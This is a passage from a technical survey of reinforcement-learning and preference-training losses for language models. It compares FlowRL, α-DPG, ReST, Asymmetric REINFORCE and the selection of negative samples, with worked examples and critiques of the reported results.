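Exponential weighting multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every problem, so wrong answers keep far more probability on hard problems. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) suggests choosing the desired success rate and calculating the weighting strength from it. A target of 99 percent requires a strength of 6.0 if the base model succeeds 20 percent of the time and 9.2 if it succeeds 1 percent.

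*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that the exponential target approaches the filtered one as the strength grows without limit. Even at strength 5, the usual objective, reward minus the KL penalty, is nearly the same for both. In the 20 percent example, it is 0.683 for the exponential target and 0.678 for the filtered one. The main argument for filtering is that, of all distributions that are never wrong, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. It therefore keeps every kind of right answer the base model could give.

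### FlowRL's loss

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, use the exponential target. Since its normalizing constant Z(x) is impractical to compute, FlowRL trains a small three-layer network to estimate log Z(x) from the model's internal representation of the prompt, while the language model trains alongside it. The loss comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to sample objects in proportion to their rewards:

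L = (log Z(x) + log π_θ(y|x) − log μ(y|x) − r/τ)²

In the 20 percent example at strength 5, Z is 30.5 and log Z is 3.42. The loss for a right answer is zero when the answer is 4.9 times as likely as under the base model, and the loss for a wrong answer is zero when its probability is 3.3 percent of its base-model value. The loss therefore stops lowering a wrong answer's probability before it reaches zero, as NCA does for a bad response.

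When answers are sampled from the current model, the average gradient of this loss is twice the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ target). Kruszewski and colleagues, repeating an earlier argument, show that the usual KL-penalized objective has the same gradient up to a constant. FlowRL's basic loss therefore has the same target as ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and approaches it in the same way. This weakens the contrast that Zhu, Cheng and colleagues draw between matching a distribution and maximizing reward.

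In practice, FlowRL trains with a modified version of this loss. It divides both log-probabilities by the answer's length, because long answers otherwise caused exploding gradients. It normalizes the rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and sets the reward strength to 15. It also weights each answer by a clipped ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. Without that weight, the 7B model's average score fell from 35.6 to 26.7.

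With length division and a strength of 15, the loss would leave wrong answers practically no probability in mixed groups. If two of eight answers are right, the normalized rewards are 1.73 and −0.58, a gap of 34.6 after multiplying by 15. Length division makes this a gap per token, so to reach zero loss, the log-probability of a 1,000-token wrong answer would have to fall by about 34,600 relative to a right answer of the same length. No ordinary training run would get near this, so the zero-loss solution hardly matters here.

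The first updates are also much like GRPO's. At the start, π_θ equals μ, so the two log-probabilities cancel. If log Z is near zero, the gradient for each answer is then GRPO's normalized reward times a constant. The log-probabilities diverge as the model moves away from μ, but their differences are small compared with rewards multiplied by 15.

### What FlowRL gained

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. For programming, they trained a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The first two columns show average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. LiveCodeBench and Codeforces test programming. All the percentages except pass@16 are averages over 16 samples per problem.

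| Training | 7B, mathematics | 32B, mathematics | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, pass@16 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 | 887 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 35.1 | 54.5 | 1,403 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 52.3 | 1,314 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 56.3 | 1,549 |

The 10-point lead over GRPO that the paper emphasizes comes from the 32B model; on the 7B model the lead is about three points. FlowRL did worse than GRPO on some tests, including the AMC23 competition problems, where the 7B model scored 54.5 with FlowRL and 64.5 with GRPO. The GRPO baseline for the 32B model may have been weak, since GRPO training lowered that model's score on the Minerva benchmark from 27.0 to 19.0.

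GPT-4o-mini rated the variety in each set of 16 solutions to competition problems on a scale of 1 to 5. FlowRL's score was nearly double that of PPO, which scored highest among the other methods. If variety were the main source of FlowRL's performance lead, that lead should grow when a model gets 16 attempts, but on LiveCodeBench it shrinks slightly, from 2.3 points over PPO to 1.8.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues also varied the strength on the 7B model. The average score was 31.3 at strength 5, 34.4 at 10, 35.6 at 15 and 35.1 at 30. Strength 5, which stays closest to the base model and leaves the most probability on wrong answers, scored lowest. However, a higher strength also makes the gradients larger, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the target.

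### Replies about the normalizing constant

Liu, Xu and colleagues replied to FlowRL in July 2026 with *GFlowRL*, which shares two authors with the earlier paper. They replaced the learned log Z with random numbers that had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Average accuracy was 36.2 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for the learned version. They infer that the small network that estimates log Z learns too slowly to be useful in a run of a few hundred steps.

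Another reason is that an error in log Z hardly changes the average update. It adds the same number to the bracket for every answer to a prompt, which contributes nothing to the average gradient when the answers come from the current model. Length division and reused samples make this only approximately true. The error mostly adds noise, which at this size is small next to rewards multiplied by 15.

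A badly wrong estimate of log Z can still destabilize training. In one FlowRL run, the gradient's size exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate log Z by averaging the values implied by each sampled answer in the group. Their method, GFlowRL, also limits outliers. It trained stably on models of up to 235 billion parameters in settings where FlowRL failed to converge, and a 14B model's Codeforces rating was 144 points higher than with FlowRL.

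*Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses the learned constant Z differently, to estimate how often the model solves each problem. With rewards of 0 and 1, Z equals 1 plus the base success rate times (e^(1/τ) − 1), so when 1/τ is 5, a Z of 30.5 implies a success rate of 20 percent. The method uses these estimates to make training more sample-efficient. The constant could therefore be useful for choosing problems even if it has little effect in the loss.

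### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. The reverse divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ target), averages over the model's own answers and is large when the model produces answers that are unlikely under the target, so it mainly penalizes bad answers. The forward divergence, KL(target ‖ π_θ), averages over the target's answers and is large when the model rarely gives answers that the target includes, so it mainly penalizes the model for missing good answers.

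Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate this with two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer. The base model gives all three about equal probability, so the filtered target gives A and B a probability of one half each. The table shows three possible models, with an exponential target of strength 5 added for comparison.

| Model: A, wrong, B | Forward, filtered target | Forward, exponential target | Reverse, exponential target |
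|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.29 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.01, 0.10, 0.89 | 1.67 | 1.65 | 0.81 |

The untrained model, which is wrong a third of the time but gives both right answers, is the best of these by forward divergence and the worst by reverse divergence. Even a model that almost never gives A scores better by reverse divergence. Switching between the filtered and exponential targets barely changes the forward values. In this example, the direction of the divergence matters more than whether wrong answers keep any probability.

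Both divergences are lowest when the model matches the target, so the direction matters only when training falls short. Dymetman, who also worked on the filtering paper, argues that in that case raising the strength narrows the model's answers. In his example, a broad model is right 93 percent of the time and keeps the three right answers in their original proportions, while a narrow model is right 98 percent of the time but gives one answer with probability 0.88. Reverse divergence is lower for the narrow model once the strength passes about 16. Yet the filtered target, which the exponential target approaches, is much closer to the broad model.

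Reverse divergence can't be used with the filtered target itself because it is infinite for any model that gives a wrong answer any probability, as every ordinary language model does. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) objects that FlowRL, which minimizes the reverse divergence, may still concentrate on a few solutions. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues chose that direction for FlowRL because they could sample from the model but not from the target.

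### Between forward and reverse

Kruszewski and colleagues get around this by sampling from the model and correcting for the target with weights. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that runs from forward at α = 0 to reverse as α approaches 1. With p for the filtered target, each sampled answer gets the weight

(p(y|x)/π_θ(y|x))^(1−α) − 1

up to a maximum of 10. The training then subtracts the average weight of the other answers to the same problem. Since p is zero for a wrong answer, its weight is always −1. For a right answer, p is the base model's probability divided by the base success rate, which the method estimates from just four samples. A more careful estimate from 128 samples showed no clear advantage.

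Take the model that gives A with probability 0.8, B with 0.1 and the wrong answer with 0.1. After subtracting the expected weight, the pushes on a sampled answer are

| Answer | Push, α = 0.25 | Push, α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| A, right and too common | −0.19 | +0.10 |
| B, right and too rare | +2.45 | +0.10 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The wrong answer gets the same penalty in both settings. Near the reverse end, A and B get the same upward push each time they appear, but A appears eight times as often as B. At α = 0.25, training pushes A down until B is as likely as A.

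Fine-tuning only on right answers should in principle preserve diversity if every sample comes from the base model, because it then minimizes the forward divergence to the filtered target. RAFT and the right-answers-only runs sampled from the updated model without correcting for the difference, so a right answer that was sampled more often by chance could keep gaining probability, reducing diversity.

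### Accuracy and coverage in theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. They trained a 7B DeepSeek prover on 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. Premise diversity measures the variety of earlier results that the proofs use.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Premise diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
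| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

All four α-DPG runs have the same target, but pass@1 ranges from 61.8 to 71.7, and pass@256 falls as pass@1 rises. At α = 0.999, the results closely resemble GRPO's. Both methods made many medium-difficulty problems easy but left many hard ones unsolved in 256 attempts. At α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolved.

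The best coverage, 177 problems, is slightly higher than the starting model's 173. The difference from GRPO, which solved 162, is more convincing. But GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs did about as well as α-DPG at α = 0.9, so a developer can get a similar compromise without a filtered target. The evidence comes from one model and one task. Small values of α also need the limit on the weights to keep training stable.

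All of these models still gave wrong answers substantial probability. With a filtered target, 28 to 38 percent of the sampled proofs were wrong. The strong KL penalty of 0.1 corresponds to an exponential target of strength 10, which leaves under half a percent on wrong answers for any problem the base model solves at least 1 percent of the time, but the model trained with it was wrong 39 percent of the time. In theory, the two targets differ by a few percent in the probability they give wrong answers, which is small compared with the errors that remain because training never reaches either target.

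## Where to draw the line between good and bad responses

In mathematics, a checker sorts answers into right and wrong before the model trains on them. Graded rewards have no natural dividing line, so the loss designer must choose one. MPO and the cut version of InfoNCA use the group mean, while A-LoL uses an estimate of the reference model's expected reward. Two responses of almost equal quality can fall on opposite sides of any line, and training may then raise the probability of one and lower that of the other.

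### Five rules and three awkward groups

The group mean works well for the running example, whose rewards of 8, 7, 3 and 2 form two clusters, but badly when all the responses are about equally good or bad. In a group rated 10, 9, 9 and 9, the mean is 9.25, so three excellent responses count as bad. With equal starting shares, MPO pushes the 10 up by 0.75 and each 9 down by 0.25, exactly as it would if the 9s were 1s. In a group rated 3, 2, 2 and 1, the 3 counts as good and gets the same upward push as the 10. If all four responses are rated 8, none is above the mean, and the model learns nothing from them.

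The table shows which responses count as good under five rules. For the last rule, suppose the model's expected reward is 8.5 on the first and third prompts and 1.5 on the second.

| Rule | 10, 9, 9, 9 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the group mean | the 10 | the 3 | none |
| Above the group median | the 10 | the 3 | none |
| Top two of the four | the 10 and one 9 | the 3 and one 2 | any two |
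| Above a fixed score of 6 | all | none | all |
| Above the model's expected reward | all | the 3 and both 2s | none |

In the running example, the median gives the same results as the mean, but it is less sensitive to extreme scores. If a reward model scored the worst response at −20 instead of 2, the mean would drop to −0.5 and the 3 would count as good, while the median would stay at 5. But splitting an even-sized group without ties at the median always counts half the responses as good. In a group rated 9, 8, 7 and 0, the 7 counts as bad along with the 0. Splitting four responses into the top two and bottom two is the same rule, with ties broken arbitrarily.

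A fixed score handles all three groups sensibly as long as a 6 means the same thing on every prompt. This is a strong assumption, because Cui and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's standard varied when it scored responses separately. A fixed score also produces many groups with only good or only bad responses. MPO can't learn from four good responses, because their combined share is always 1, and its loss is undefined for four bad ones. Only a loss that trains on each response separately can use the group of 8s.

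If the goal is to maximize expected reward, a response with a reward of 2 is good when the model averages 1.5, because making that response more likely raises the average. But the average is hard to estimate from a few samples. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 2, the mean of four of the model's own samples has a standard error of 1 point, and the mean of 32 samples has a standard error of about 0.35 points.

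### Scores near the line

Judges also make errors. Suppose two responses are truly worth 5.1 and 4.9, and the judge's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the scores averages 0.2 and has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. It is negative 44 percent of the time, so the judge puts the responses in the wrong order almost as often as the right one. For true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 points, the order is wrong 24, 8 and 0.2 percent of the time.

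If these two responses are in a group with responses that score 8 and 2, and the line is at 5, a hard cut places both on the correct side 29 percent of the time and both on the wrong side 21 percent of the time. The other 50 percent of the time, they land on the same side. When both are wrong, MPO starts by pushing the worse response up by 0.25 and the better one down by 0.25. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of prompts, so near the line a hard cut mostly adds noise. A consistent bias, such as one towards longer answers, is more harmful because it decides most of the close cases the same way.

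Leaving out responses that score between 4 and 6 reduces these errors. The response worth 4.9 then counts as good 14 percent of the time instead of 46 percent. But training also skips it 68 percent of the time, and a group whose scores all fall between 4 and 6 contributes nothing.

Soft targets are the least sensitive to small errors. If the judge scores the four responses correctly and τ = 5, InfoNCA gives the middle two responses targets of 0.233 and 0.224. Swapping their scores changes each target by only 0.009. This advantage disappears when τ is tiny, because the response with the highest score gets nearly the whole target. If the best two responses have true scores of 8.1 and 7.9, the worse of them gets it 44 percent of the time.

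### ReST: raising the threshold in rounds

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, drew the line at a set reward score and raised it during training. ReST alternates between two steps. In the Grow step, the current model writes many responses to each prompt, which join the original training data. In the Improve step, the model trains only on the responses whose reward exceeds the threshold, using ordinary likelihood training. The Improve step repeats on the same data with a higher threshold each time.

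ReST's first threshold must be above the average reward of the whole dataset, rather than the average for each prompt's group of responses. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the available thresholds were 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Each increase leaves fewer examples, so Gulcehre and colleagues lowered the learning rate each time to limit overfitting. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, and using each batch several times reduces how often new ones are needed.

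"Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling" tests ReST on machine translation, with a learned quality metric as the reward. The table shows average rewards, on a scale of 0 to 100, for German-to-English translation.

| Training | Average reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 70.9 | 16 million |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 million |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
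| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 million |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 71.6 | 24 million |

The second and third rows use the same generated data, so the rise from 71.9 to 77.8 comes from filtering and the accompanying extra training. PPO also lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, an older measure of overlap with human translations, while ReST's BLEU score did not change.

A higher threshold selects for responses the judge overrates as well as for better ones. If the judge's error varies as much as true quality does, a response that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average. Human ratings in the ReST experiments are consistent with this problem. Raters preferred every version of ReST to the model trained on the original data, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model. A second Grow step raised the reward further,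 but human raters scored one Grow step highest. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the reward model becoming less reliable as the policy moves away from the data it started with.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023) describes RAFT as a special case of ReST with one Improve step per Grow step and a fixed quantile as the threshold. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) similarly simplified ReST to one round of generation and one of training per iteration, and applied it to code and mathematics. When rewards are only right or wrong, any threshold between the two values selects the same responses, so raising it has no effect.

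### Asymmetric REINFORCE: the line as a baseline

ReST ignores everything below its threshold. A loss that also pushes responses down needs a baseline, the reward at which the push changes direction. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, treat this baseline, V, as a setting to choose. Their method maximizes

the average of (r(x,y) − V) · log π_θ(y|x) over the sampled responses

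In the running example, V = 5 gives weights of 3, 2, −2 and −3. Lowering V to 2.5 gives 5.5, 4.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so only the worst response has a negative weight. At V = 1, all four weights are positive.

If the current model generated the responses, V has no effect on the average update, for the same reason that an error in FlowRL's log Z has almost none. But many systems train on responses from an older copy of the model, because generating and scoring new ones takes time. In that case, V affects the model that training produces.

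Arnal and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which every possible response has its own logit. Let ν(y) be the probability that the sampling model writes response y, and let R be the sampling model's expected reward. The average push on the logit of y is

ν(y) · (r(y) − V) − (R − V) · π_θ(y)

The first part stays constant during training. If V is below R, the second part lowers a response's logit more strongly as the response becomes more likely, so training can settle on a mixture of responses. If V equals R, the second part is zero. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, and the response with the largest ν(y) · (r(y) − V) ends up with all the probability, barring ties. If V is above R, the second part raises the logits of responses that are already likely, and the outcome depends on the starting point.

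Suppose the sampling model gives the responses with rewards 8, 7, 3 and 2 the probabilities in the second column, so that R = 4.9. The other columns show where training ends for four values of V:

| Response | Sampling model | V = 1 | V = 3 | V = 4 | V = 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 (reward 8) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0 |
| y_2 (reward 7) | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1 |
| y_3 (reward 3) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
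| y_4 (reward 2) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

At V = 4.9, the model keeps only the 7, which it favors over the 8 because the 7 is four times as common in the samples. Later sampling can't recover the 8, because the model no longer writes it. At V = 1, the 8 gains probability, but the two bad responses also remain.

A second theorem covers repeated rounds in which each trained model becomes the next sampling model. If V is below R at the start, no round lowers the expected reward. The process reaches the best possible reward only if V is below some critical value, which depends on the initial model and can be lower than R. Setting V very low meets both conditions but slows training.

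Arnal and colleagues tested the theory on a problem with 100 possible actions and an expected reward R of about 0.54. The trained policy still used many actions when the baseline V was just below R, but only one when V reached R. Over 40 rounds of training, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to worse final policies than baselines of 0.5 or less, so a baseline can be too high even when it is below the expected reward.

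### The baseline in language models

For language models, Arnal and colleagues set V to the group mean plus an adjustment, δ. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, sampling eight solutions per problem and giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They replaced the sampling model only every 250 training steps.

Training accuracy tended to rise as δ approached zero from below, and test accuracy rose less clearly. When δ was zero or higher, both collapsed, and they did so sooner for larger δ. All seven Llama runs with δ = 0 collapsed, whereas runs with δ = −0.1 were more stable. Arnal and colleagues suggest −0.1 as a conservative setting but want larger tests before drawing firm conclusions. Their loss has no KL penalty and no limit on the probability ratio, so a method with either may remain stable with the baseline at the mean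 (δ = 0).

The effect of a 0.1 shift depends on how many answers in the group are right. If one of eight is right, the mean reward is −0.75 and each wrong answer has a weight of −0.25, which the shift raises to −0.15. If all eight are wrong, the shift raises each weight from 0 to +0.1, so training makes these wrong answers slightly more likely.

Lowering the baseline adds the same extra weight to every sampled response, so it is equivalent to adding ordinary likelihood training on all of them, good and bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the added term as imitation of the older policy, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes it as a regularizer that keeps the model close to the data. On this reading, bad responses get a small upward push to keep training stable, much as a KL penalty leaves them some probability. Arnal and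 colleagues give a different intuition, that a model has little to learn from another model's failures. The two accounts are compatible because lowering the baseline also weakens the push against bad responses.

In an independent comparison, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 over seven mathematics tests, while GRPO averaged 46.4. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored higher on MATH500 (79.2 to 70.2) but lower on AMC23 and both years of AIME.

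### Choosing among the bad responses

A model can easily write dozens of responses to a prompt, and most of those below the line add little to training. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, tested three ways of choosing which ones to push down. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 32 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model scored them. The loss contrasted the best response with several bad ones. The three methods choose the bad ones as follows:

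- Bottom-k takes the lowest-rated responses.
- Coreset groups the responses into clusters of similar meaning and takes the lowest-rated response from each cluster.
- Opt-Select chooses responses so that every response in the pool is close in meaning to one of them, with more weight on covering the low-rated ones.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
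| Before training | 28.4 | 26.9 | 7.93 |
| Best against worst (SimPO) | 47.6 | 34.6 | 7.51 |
| Bottom-k | 50.8 | 35.3 | 8.11 |
| Coreset | 52.4 | 39.4 | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6 | 37.9 | 7.96 |

Bottom-k often picked near-duplicates, so spreading the choices might help. Clustering raised the score by 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is about the size of the standard error in similar experiments, and by a more encouraging 4.1 points on Arena-Hard.

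Clustering can also select good responses as bad ones. For example, a cluster with rewards of 9, 9 and 8 would contribute its 8 as a bad response. Opt-Select may also favor covering a large cluster of good responses over covering a few terrible ones. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and its weights are exp(r̄ − r_i), so the worst response can weigh at most 2.7 times as much as the best. Gupta and colleagues prove that Opt-Select is optimal if pushing one response down also lowers similar responses but leaves the best response unaffected. The work on likelihood displacement gives reason to doubt that the best response is unaffected.

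*Finding the Sweet Spot* examines how low the reward of a single rejected response should be. The usual method, DPO on the best and worst samples, did not give reliably better results as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, and results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse. To find out why, the researchers drew 200 responses per prompt and tested the 21 pairings described earlier on each of four models.

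The best results came from pairing a chosen response that had the maximum reward, or a reward two standard deviations above the mean, with a rejected response about two standard deviations below the mean. With two standard deviations on each side, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2 percent, about three points higher than with the best and worst responses. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6 percent. Training on the best and worst responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which may be a sign of overfitting, according to the paper. It may also be that the worst of 200 responses is often broken text that the model rarely writes, so lowering its probability teaches the model little and possibly reduces the probability of better text.

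When there are too few samples to locate that point, the paper recommends rejecting the worst of five random samples. If rewards are normally distributed, however, the worst of five averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and it is more than two below just 11 percent of the time. The method still improved results as the pool for the chosen response grew, up to a certain size, so the exact position may matter less than avoiding the extreme tail. The worst of 32 normally distributed samples averages about 2.1 standard deviations below the mean, which may be why taking the lowest-rated responses worked reasonably well in *AMPO* but not with 200 samples.

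### Plausible wrong answers

In mathematics, all wrong answers may have the same reward, so distance from the mean doesn't distinguish the useful ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* selects wrong answers by how convincing they are. The researchers trained a 7B Qwen model to write convincing mistakes. The model received a high reward for a well-formatted wrong answer, with bonuses if a reward model and a language-model judge rated the reasoning highly. Right answers received little reward, and badly formatted answers received −1. The researchers then trained the target model with DPO, pairing its own right answers with these mistakes.

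The printed averages, including those given earlier for Llama, divide the sum of seven test scores by eight. Dividing by seven gives these results:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Then DPO with plausible wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

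The gains over reinforcement learning alone are between 0.3 and 0.6 points, and the 2.03 percent improvement in the abstract doesn't follow from the table. On the 7B model, a 4.8-point gain on ARC, a set of science questions, more than accounts for the increase. The drops in score from ordinary wrong answers are more striking, especially on the 3B model, but the ordinary and plausible answers came from different sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of plausibility.

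Another test in the same paper shows that treating good responses as bad can hurt a model. The researchers removed the requirement that rejected answers be wrong, so some may have been right. Training the original 7B model against these answers lowered its average on five mathematics tests from 33.3 to 27.0, while training against answers that had to be wrong raised it to 34.5. The mean-based rule makes the same kind of mistake when it counts three responses rated 9 as bad.

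### Which rule for which data

When a program marks answers right or wrong, it already separates good responses from bad ones, so the only choice left is the baseline. The group mean is reasonable if the current model has just written the answers. If the samples are many updates old, a baseline slightly below the mean is safer, as long as slightly reinforcing the answers in all-wrong groups does no harm.

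UltraFeedback needs more caution, because its groups are small, other models wrote the responses, and one-point differences may be noise. Soft targets with a τ of several points suit such data. A developer who prefers a hard cut could skip any group whose rewards span less than three points. This would remove the group rated 10, 9, 9, 9 and the group rated 3, 2, 2, 1, but keep the running example. None of the studies above tests this rule.

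When a developer has dozens of fresh samples from the model itself, the experiments support contrasting the best response with responses one to two standard deviations below the mean reward and leaving out those with middling rewards. Clustering may help further if the selected responses are near-duplicates, but the developer should first exclude high-reward responses from the set treated as bad.

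When a dataset has only one response per prompt, there are no others to compare it with, so the threshold has to be an estimate of the expected reward, as in A-LoL, or a fixed score. A fixed threshold works best when scores mean the same thing for every prompt, as they roughly do with a translation metric, and human ratings can show when raising it stops helping. If training uses only the good responses, a fixed threshold below 8 also lets the model learn from a group of four responses that all score 8, which would provide no training signal if the threshold were the group mean.
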